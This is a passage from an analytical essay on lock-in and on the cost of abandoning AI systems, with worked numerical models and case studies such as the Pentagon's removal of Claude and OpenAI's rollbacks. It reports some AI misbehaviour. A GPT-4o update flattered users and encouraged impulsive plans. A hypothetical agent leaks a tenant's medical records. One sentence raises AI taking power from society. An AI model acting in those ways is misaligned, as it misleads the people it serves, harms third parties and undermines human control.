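In a simple version, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 8 + *a* from A and 10 + *b* from B.

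At first, everyone picks their favourite. Once A leads by more than two, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone picks A from then on. Since the order of arrival is random, the contest is like a series of coin tosses that ends when one side is three ahead, which takes nine people on average. If each adopter added only 0.1, the winner would need a lead of more than 20, and the contest would take 441 people on average. Strong increasing returns therefore leave much less time to find out which technology is better.

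The result becomes harder to change as A's lead grows. When A leads by 20 adopters, B must improve by more than 18 to win back even the people who prefer B, and by more than 22 to win the others. Each further adopter of A raises both figures by 1. Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model, that small subsidies to the losing technology have no effect, while large ones can shift the market and drive out the leader.

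The winner may also be the worse choice. Suppose the people who prefer A value B at only 4, while those who prefer B still value A at 8. If everyone uses the same technology, A is better on average. But B still wins three times in ten, because a run of early arrivals who prefer B can put it far enough ahead.

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, describes another of Arthur's cases, in which everybody has the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while option B is worth 4 and gains 3. Each person sensibly picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B could sell it cheaply at first. With these numbers, discounts totalling a little over 63, spread across the first twenty customers, would make B the better choice for everyone after them. The company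 could then raise its price and recover the money.

Their objection matters for AI because companies own the leading models and can cut prices to win customers, whereas Arthur assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology. His model better fits an open standard, such as a common format for connecting AI agents to databases. He also assumed that nobody can delay their choice. He noted that both technologies may survive if the benefits of wider adoption level off.

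In the 1983 version, people keep whatever they first choose, and later adoptions don't affect them. The model therefore explains why newcomers keep joining the leader, but not how hard it is for existing users to leave. Economists study that difficulty by looking at *switching costs*, such as retraining staff and converting files.

### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example, and it combines increasing returns with switching costs. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard so that his machine's metal typebars would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. During that decade, rival designs did away with typebars, and some used a layout called Ideal,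 whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars started offering QWERTY as an option.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers taught on QWERTY from the start. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, which gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, but rearranging the keys on a machine was cheap, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists already knew.

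David also thought the market had chosen badly. August Dvorak and a colleague had patented another layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on the layout's history, accepts that the Navy experiments were biased at best and may have been fabricated. In the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis trusted more, Dvorak typists were ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. If a typist needed 100 hours to retrain and became 5% faster, she would have to type for about 2,000 hours to get that time back.

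Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replied that a 2% to 6% advantage should normally be enough to beat a rival, so something must have held the Dvorak layout back. That is probably true, but the obstacle may simply have been the cost of retraining, in which case typists were right to stay with QWERTY.

Puffert thinks each argument is partly right. Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons spread QWERTY, and the early history probably did matter. But their claim that switching now would not be worth it appears to be correct. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that an early lead can last for a century, but it does little to show that users would be better off leaving.

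British coal wagons are a stronger example of waste. The wagons were small, old and badly maintained, and many belonged to the collieries. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, and the law made them carry the old ones or compensate the owners. The small wagons survived until the state took over the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Van Vleck argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited.

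### Why nobody wants to leave first

Users may stay with a technology even when they would all gain by leaving together. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed how this can happen when people have to move gradually. The first to leave can't easily work with those still using the old technology, so incompatibility hurts them most. Farrell and Saloner call the resulting delay *excess inertia*.

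Suppose the benefits agency and nine others share an AI platform. Each agency gains 20 by leaving but loses 4 for every partner that stays, because somebody has to convert the files the two exchange.

| Partners that have already left | What the next agency gains by leaving |
|---|---|
| 0 | −16 |
| 2 | −8 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 20 |

An agency gains by leaving only if at least five of the other nine have already left. If all ten left together, they would gain a total of 200, but an agency that leaves first loses 16. Each agency can therefore truthfully report that leaving isn't worth it, and an auditor who examined them one by one would agree.

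Two remedies are fairly cheap. A finance ministry could compensate the early leavers. The first four agencies would lose 16, 12, 8 and 4 by leaving, and the fifth would break even, so slightly more than 40 in total would get five of them out and make leaving profitable for the rest. Alternatively, each agency could sign an agreement to leave that takes effect only when six have signed. Each of the six would then have four partners still on the platform and would gain 4. If too few signed, nobody would lose anything.

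Farrell and Saloner found that the opposite mistake, *excess momentum*, is also possible. People who switch may ignore the harm to those they leave behind on the old technology. If six of ten agencies leave a sound platform because they prefer a newer one, the other four may have to follow and end up worse off.

Laboratory evidence partly supports both sides. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) cites experiments by Hossain and Morgan in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced this result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. These changes looked harmless and left the better platform just as attractive, so whether a group escapes a worse platform may depend on details that are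 easy to overlook.

Railways show that large groups can sometimes coordinate. By the 1870s, North America had six widely used track gauges (the distance between the rails). According to Puffert, a common gauge emerged quickly once demand for long-distance transport grew, partly through mergers and partly through cooperation among independent companies. But Spain still has its own gauge, because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars. Coordination was easier in North America because the railways wanted to exchange traffic and could see what they would gain, whereas agencies that share a faulty claims system may not agree that it has a fault.

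### What moving costs at each layer

An organisation that uses AI depends on several layers of technology, each with its own switching costs. Chips are the lowest layer. To move software tuned for one manufacturer's chips to another's, engineers have to rewrite and retune it, and many of them know Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, best. This work takes specialists and time, but the supplier does it, not the benefits agency. It is also feasible for a large developer. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

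The next layer is the cloud, the rented computers that run the system and hold its data. Copying the data out is cheap. At a typical list price of about 9 cents a gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes would cost about $9,000, and in 2024 the largest providers began waiving the fee for customers who leave entirely. Rewriting software that relies on one provider's databases and security tools costs far more. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year. Some customers no doubt stayed because they were satisfied, so the figure doesn't measure how many were stuck.

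Changing the model can be as simple as editing a line of code. Most of the work is in checking that the new model does the job. Suppose the present system gets 5% of claims wrong and a replacement would get 7% wrong. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, the agency would need people to assess about 1,000 claims independently. At two hours a claim, that is 50 hours for each of its forty assessors. An agency with no assessors could still change models, but it would have to trust the results the new supplier reported.

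AI agents also need connections to databases and other software. If three models each needed their own connector to 20 databases, programmers would build 60 connectors. With a common standard, they need only 23, one for each model and each database. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. The standard reduces the programming, but the owner of each database still has to decide what a new agent may read or change. The housing department could delay the benefits agency's move by taking three months to approve the new agent.

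Stored data and memory vary more in how easily they can be moved. Ordinary documents are easy to copy. Many systems also convert them into lists of numbers so that they can be searched by meaning. A different model usually needs a new set, but producing one is a routine computing job. If the supplier has trained its own model further on the agency's past decisions, the agency can take the decisions but usually not the adjusted model. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that established software companies are raising switching costs by using AI to personalise their products and build them into customers' daily work. Rules that give customers a right to move their data help only with what the supplier can hand over.

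The last layer, security certification, mostly adds delay. Governments often require an approved assessment before a cloud service may handle sensitive information, and in the United States this has often taken a year or more. During that time, an agency may be barred from using a better model that already exists. Classified military networks have even stricter requirements, and the US military has had to replace Claude in some of its systems.

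The large cloud providers sell models from several developers, so an agency can often change its model while keeping its data, connections and much of its security approval in place. If it changes its cloud provider, it may have to move the data, rebuild the connections and repeat the security approval. Customers can therefore have a wide choice of models and still be very unlikely to leave their cloud provider.

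### Lock-in to delegation itself

Organisations could also become locked in to a way of working, whichever supplier they use. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who accept AI output with little or no checking. The value of doing so is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *n* is the number of people who already delegate in this way, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the cost in effort, and *r* is the gain from each other person who does the same. In Arthur's model, the first term would be fixed. Hila instead lets quality change as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output.

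For example, suppose quality starts at 80 and falls by 2 with each adopter, the effort cost is 4, and *r* is 1. Delegation is worth 20 to the first adopter. After twenty people have adopted it, quality has halved to 40, but delegation is worth 30, so people find it more attractive even though the results are worse. With an *r* of 0.25, it would be worth only 15 after twenty adoptions. In this example, delegation becomes more attractive as more people adopt it if *r* is above 0.5, which is the quality lost per adopter divided by the effort cost.

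So the size of *r* matters a great deal, and Hila has no data on it. The paper expects a large effect because careful workers fall behind their competitors when most others produce more by skipping the checks. That is plausible for consultants or programmers who compete for work. But the equation represents this penalty for holding out as a benefit to those who delegate. A benefits agency has no competitors, so its *r* would come mainly from sharing formats and procedures with its partners.

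The paper is also inconsistent about quality. Under the condition given with the equation, quality falls from the first adopter onward, but the text says it may rise at first and fall only beyond some threshold. If the text is right, moderate delegation would improve quality, and the practical problem would be knowing when to stop. The evidence on lost skills is too mixed to show where such a threshold might be. Developers also keep releasing better models, so quality could rise over time even if people check less.

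Dividing quality by effort causes another problem. A system that is right half as often as a human assessor but takes a hundredth of the effort would score fifty times higher on the first term. Few people would accept that trade for disability claims. A better formula would subtract the harm from errors, including harm to people other than the user.

Hila describes the outcome as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone delegates although all would be better off if everyone checked. The equation alone doesn't show this, because in the example with an *r* of 1, the users end up with 30, more than they started with. There is a collective loss only if one counts people outside the equation, such as wrongly refused claimants, or adds the benefits of widespread checking, as Hila does in a separate table of payoffs.

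According to the paper, a lasting minority of people who insist on checking could prevent this outcome, and so could institutions that require audits and records of where each result came from. For the benefits agency, a rule requiring checks will probably work better if its partners have the same rule. If the housing department accepts unchecked results within a day, the agency will find it hard to defend taking a week.

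### When many firms rely on a few suppliers

Financial regulators have paid particular attention to shared suppliers because trouble at one bank can spread to others. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main ways AI could make the financial system less stable. It also warned that firms using similar models and data might buy and sell at the same time.

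The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of British financial firms in the same month. The three AI model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, up from 18% in 2022. For cloud services, the top three accounted for 73%. These figures, now two years old, measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much they relied on it.

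In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks at once. The European Union went further in November 2025, when its financial regulators named 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical to the financial sector, placing them under direct supervision.

Market concentration can make leaving harder because it can force many customers to leave at once. Suppose a supplier with 40% of the market has to shut down its model, and its rivals have no spare capacity. The rivals would have to expand by two thirds to take on all its customers. If the supplier had 10% of the market, they would have to expand by only a ninth. The ten agencies in the earlier example were better off leaving together because they could keep exchanging files. But if they all needed the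 same rival's computers, or the same few hundred retired assessors, leaving together would make each exit more expensive.

An exit plan that works for one firm may fail if every firm uses it at once. Each bank could honestly tell its regulator that it would move to a particular rival AI supplier within a month, and every bank might name the same one. Only someone who can see all the plans, such as the regulator, would notice. Moving also wouldn't help if the rival's model had the same fault as the one the banks were leaving.

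### What it cost to remove Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, was among the largest makers of equipment for mobile networks. The United States and Britain recently decided that relying on it was a security risk and forced a large-scale exit. The equipment wasn't AI, but this was a reversal of a decision to trust, and it gives some idea of the cost of leaving shared infrastructure.

In the United States, a law of March 2020 set up a programme to pay smaller telephone companies to remove equipment made by two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided 1.9 billion dollars in December 2020. The telephone companies initially asked for about 5.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission put the reasonable cost at 4.98 billion. In July 2022, it told them that it could cover only about 40% of their approved costs. They had a year from their first payment to finish the work, but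 many needed extensions. Congress authorised the missing 3.08 billion in December 2024.

The British government first capped Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks at 35%. BT, one of the country's largest operators, expected the cap to cost it 500 million pounds. In July 2020, the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions would delay the introduction of 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to 2 billion pounds. Operators also had to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which directs traffic. The government moved that deadline from January to December 2023, but BT still had some 2G and 3G traffic on Huawei equipment when the new deadline passed.

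Part of the difficulty was what David called technical interrelatedness. Early 5G equipment worked alongside a network's existing 4G equipment, and operators generally needed both from the same manufacturer. So removing Huawei's 5G equipment could mean replacing 4G equipment that still worked.

This was a fairly easy case in several respects. Operators had to replace Huawei's equipment, but nobody proposed to do without mobile phones. Ericsson and Nokia sold equipment that did the same job and met the same international standards. The operators knew where their masts were, and Huawei's equipment kept working while they replaced it. Even so, the first American budget covered well under half of the cost.

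Replacing an AI system doesn't require work on masts, so it could be much faster and cheaper. But an organisation may not know everywhere it uses a particular model, especially when the model is part of software it bought from a supplier. Two governments' experience with one kind of hardware isn't a sound basis for estimating the time or cost of replacing AI, but it does suggest that a government planning a forced exit should survey what it has to replace before setting the budget, and should pay smaller users promptly.

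### Whether AI is making it easier to leave

Some economists think that technological lock-in is rare, because users find ways to coordinate and companies make their products work together when that is profitable. Parts of the AI market fit this view. Many suppliers accept requests in a format that a competitor introduced, and several popular coding tools let programmers choose another company's model from a menu. Rival typewriter makers did something similar when they offered QWERTY keyboards. A new AI company doesn't have to persuade customers to relearn how they work if it can copy the arrangement they already know.

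AI can also do some of the work of switching systems. Klotz reports that small teams with coding agents can now build in days or weeks what once took large teams months. An index of American software companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026 because investors expected customers to build their own products instead of renting them. A customer that can credibly threaten to do this may get better terms without leaving.

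Klotz thinks the prediction is overstated for most business software. Common estimates put operation, maintenance and improvement at 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. If a program costs 30 to build and 70 to run and maintain, agents that cut the building cost by four fifths reduce the total from 100 to 76. Agents may also make maintenance cheaper, but Klotz warns that the code they write could complicate it. His analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure what companies saved. He concludes that building is most attractive for simple tools and for software that sets a company apart, while heavily regulated and critical systems are mostly still better to buy. A disability payments system is both heavily regulated and critical, so it falls in the second group.

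A company that builds its own software with AI owns the code but relies on outside models to write and maintain it. Klotz describes this as a hybrid of making and buying. The company now depends on AI models instead of a software supplier, which may be an improvement, since it can choose among several models.

All of this makes it easier for the benefits agency to replace its model, but does less to help it withdraw. The agency could bring in a rival's model by the end of the month and have an agent convert the files for the housing department. The same agent could also rebuild the screens that assessors once used and restore the old application form, but it couldn't supply the answers missing from three years of files.

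## What happened when deployed AI was withdrawn

Few organisations have publicly taken a working AI system out of service. The most complete record comes from the US Department of Defense, which spent about seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's model Claude from its networks. Other AI systems took over the work, as in most other known cases. The companies best known for bringing back human workers also kept their AI systems.

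### How the US military came to depend on Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. For over a year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

Claude's best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and select targets. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarised information and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

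A person close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping models was simple, but Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* described a harder task. Two people familiar with Maven said it used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

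Both accounts could be true. An engineer can connect a new model in minutes, but the model may respond worse to prompts tuned for the old one.

### The order to remove it

The Pentagon dropped Claude because of a dispute over how the military could use it, not because it had performed badly. The department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except for the Pentagon and some others, which were given six months (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

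According to CBS News, a memo of 6 March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. Units could ask to keep Claude for longer, but only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and only with a plan to limit the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

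Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the March memo's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The two memos were almost identical, but the second left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

### Why some users held back

Many of the people carrying out the order disliked it. In interviews that Air Force Times published during the phase-out, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors said Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor said that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

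A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were delaying the move away from Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. Each new workflow would also have to be rebuilt, so the work required to switch was still growing after the order to stop using Claude.

Others expected the government and Anthropic to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly for that reason, and contractors wondered whether to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Delay can make sense for a single office. Suppose moving to another model costs 10, moving back after a settlement costs 6, and leaving the move to the last minute adds 4. If there is a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline, moving now costs 10 plus 40% of 6, or 12.4 on average. Waiting costs 14 only if there is no settlement, so it averages 60% of 14, or 8.4. With these costs,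 the office should expect to save by waiting if it thinks the chance of a settlement is above 20%.

An organisation that wants to leave quickly therefore has to convince its own staff that it won't change its mind. The Pentagon may have made this harder by moving the deadline and softening the memo.

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He also expected lost productivity. One official said staff were already doing some of Claude's tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel.

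### How long the removal took

By mid-March, Claude was supporting US operations in Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said then that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems, but the delay was at most 39 days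 when measured from Hegseth's original deadline.

The last 10% doesn't seem to have taken unusually long. The first 90% took 195 days, and at that average pace the rest would have taken another 22 days, until 2 October. Exemptions may have helped by removing the hardest cases. It is unclear whether Michael's 90% referred to systems, users or tasks.

Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 Saunders had suggested. His estimate was for a new system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed only the model inside it. The Pentagon also had other suppliers ready. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting, and xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon also controls much of its own approval process, so it could presumably prioritize the new models. A benefits agency that has to wait for outside approval can't count on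 the same speed.

The courts had little effect on the timetable. On 27 August, the day the original deadline expired, a federal judge struck down the blacklisting, according to Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling blocked the wider campaign, including the attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). Most of the work had already moved by 25 September, when, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), an appeals court hearing a separate case upheld the blacklisting.

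### Whether the new models were as good

Later accounts of Maven's transition away from Claude are hard to reconcile with the spring's reports that Palantir had to rebuild software and that staff had gone back to doing some tasks by hand. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

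The accounts may differ partly because the complaints came early in the phase-out and the substitutes improved during it. But neither Michael nor Sankar gave error rates, and both had reason to describe the change as painless, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company supplies Maven. The contractors who praised Claude had also spent months learning to use it, which would make any replacement feel worse at first.

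Kahn raised a danger that users' opinions wouldn't reveal. People who have worked with one model for months know which of its answers to check, and they may keep looking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Suppose both models get 5% of answers wrong, and users catch 80% of the old model's errors but only half of the new one's. They would miss errors in 1% of the old model's answers and 2.5% of the new one's. Until users learned the kinds of mistakes it made, the new model would be as safe as the old one only if it got no more than 2% of answers wrong.

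An agency that replaces its model because of a known fault could therefore let more errors through for a while, even if the new model is slightly better. It should probably check a larger share of claims in the first months after the change than in the last months before it.

The new supplier also did not give the Pentagon all the freedom it had demanded. According to Scientific American, OpenAI initially accepted the department's terms, but after protests from its staff and the public, it hastily added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

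### What going back to people would have required

The Pentagon removed one company's AI but kept using models from others. Sankar said that it now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already included Google's Gemini. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, even if there had been no dispute.

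Sankar also gave figures that suggest how much harder withdrawal would have been. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If the 50 people worked ordinary eight-hour days, they spent 4,000 hours on the plan, a thousand times as many. To produce such a plan every working day without AI, the military would need about 500 planners. Sankar was promoting his own product, and his figures leave out the work of checking the plan. But even if he exaggerated tenfold, the military would have to find and train a large staff during a war to return to the old method.

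The tasks that went back to Excel are the only reported sign of withdrawal. They were a stopgap in some offices.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the gap to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the models to their email. Because the official was comparing an unrestricted product with a restricted one, most of the gap might have remained even if the Pentagon had kept Claude.

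### When a model disappears without notice

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the substitutes, but users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suddenly lost access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Customers had had little time to build anything around them, and most could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. A year later, the same suspension could have stopped work at every organisation that had rebuilt its procedures around them.

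The harm from suspending a system suddenly depends on whether the work can wait. At two hours a claim, the benefits agency's forty remaining assessors could decide 160 claims a day, compared with 3,600 when there were nine hundred. Without the system, the backlog would grow by more than 3,400 claims a day, reaching about 17,000 after five working days. If the system then returned, it might clear them overnight, so the harm would be a week's delay. If it never returned, the backlog would keep growing at that rate.

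OpenAI reversed a model update faster and more successfully in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

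OpenAI could easily withdraw the update because it still had the old version, which worked the same way for users, and nobody had organised their work around a model that was a few days old. The company was worse at detecting the problem. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in trials with users, but none of the tests before release specifically checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

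Four months later, OpenAI withdrew the version it had restored. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-5 was better by most technical measures, but users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested loudly. Some had tuned their creative work to its style, and others described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying customers.

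OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its decision. Users' attachment to a model makes it harder to withdraw, and a supplier that compares two models only on test scores will miss this.

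### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

In an older case, from the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT, then only four months old, in Italy. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy notices and age checks.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's ChatGPT ban to study how much programmers depended on the tool, comparing more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose at the same time, so many programmers probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by learning to work without it.

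Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), casts doubt on the headline figure. Using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Before the ban, the less experienced programmers may have been using ChatGPT badly, or spending time on it that they could have spent programming. Neither paper is much evidence of what would happen if programmers lost the agents of 2026, which do far more of the work than ChatGPT did then.

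### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that changed its mind about AI. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a human.

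However, Klarna kept the assistant. By late 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the supposed retreat. Klarna had reversed its decision to make customers rely on AI alone, but it had not returned the assistant's work to people.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course sooner. In July 2025, it announced 45 customer-service job cuts, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were having to answer phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologised, said the jobs weren't redundant and offered the staff the chance to stay.

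The bank could reverse its decision within weeks because it hadn't yet lost the 45 workers. If the dispute had lasted a year, many of them would probably have found other jobs. The union also helped detect the error, because its members could see the queue of calls and had a strong reason to report it. By contrast, claimants whom the benefits agency wrongly refuses can't see one another's cases.

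In a 2026 survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing agent, so reversals by businesses may be common. But a rollback can mean anything from restoring an earlier version for an afternoon to closing the service, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people went back to doing the work themselves. Frequent rollbacks could even be a good sign, if companies are noticing faults early and can still act on them.

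### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time in use | Depth of integration | Available substitute | Kind of reversal | Time taken | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Over a year | Deep in Maven, lighter elsewhere | Several rival models | Replacement | About 7 months | Lost workflows, some manual work; total unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 3 days | Probably slight | Probably earlier models | Sudden suspension | Immediate | Unknown |
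| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, 2025 | A few days | Slight | The previous version | Replacement | About a day, once begun | Harm from bad advice, unmeasured |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | 15 months at first removal | Personal habits and attachment | GPT-5 and later models | Replacement, undone and then repeated | Immediate, then two weeks' notice | Users' distress, lost working methods |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Individual use | Older methods, or evading the block | Forced withdrawal, partly evaded | Immediate; lasted four weeks | Brief disruption; size disputed |
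| Klarna, 2025 | Over a year | Most customer chats | Newly recruited people | Partial withdrawal | Gradual | Lower service quality beforehand |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Short | One call-handling service | Staff still in post | Cancelled job cuts | About a month | Apology and continued wages |

The Pentagon had built Claude into its work and took about seven months to stop using it, whereas OpenAI reversed a days-old update in about a day. This fits the expectation that AI systems become harder to leave the more they are used. But GPT-4o and, in Italy, ChatGPT became unavailable at once after months of use, because OpenAI cut off access whether or not users were ready. The Pentagon had also given itself six months and needed slightly more, so the deadline may partly explain how long it took. Nobody knows how fast it could have moved if it had lost access to Claude overnight. Removing Huawei's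 equipment from telephone networks took years, which suggests that software is quicker to replace, though the two jobs have little in common.

No one in the seven cases proved unable to carry on without the system, but seven cases are too few to be very reassuring. If a third of all attempts to leave an AI system failed, and outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance that all seven succeeded. The sample is also biased, because an organisation that finds leaving too difficult will usually keep the system and say nothing, so it would never appear in a table of withdrawals.

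None of these cases involved the benefits agency's hardest problem either, which is returning the work to people when only forty assessors are left. The Pentagon had other models, the Commonwealth Bank still had its staff, and Klarna could hire from outside.

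## Steps that cannot be taken back

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within about a day because it ran every copy of the model itself. A developer that has published a model can't withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. If an AI agent sends a tenant's medical records to a landlord, no one can make the landlord forget them. Some researchers think a whole society could also lose the ability to take power back from AI, but they rely more on theory than on evidence.

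### Publishing a model's weights

Anyone can download and copy the weights of an open-weight model, then run it on suitable computers without contacting the publisher. The publisher therefore cannot shut down those copies.

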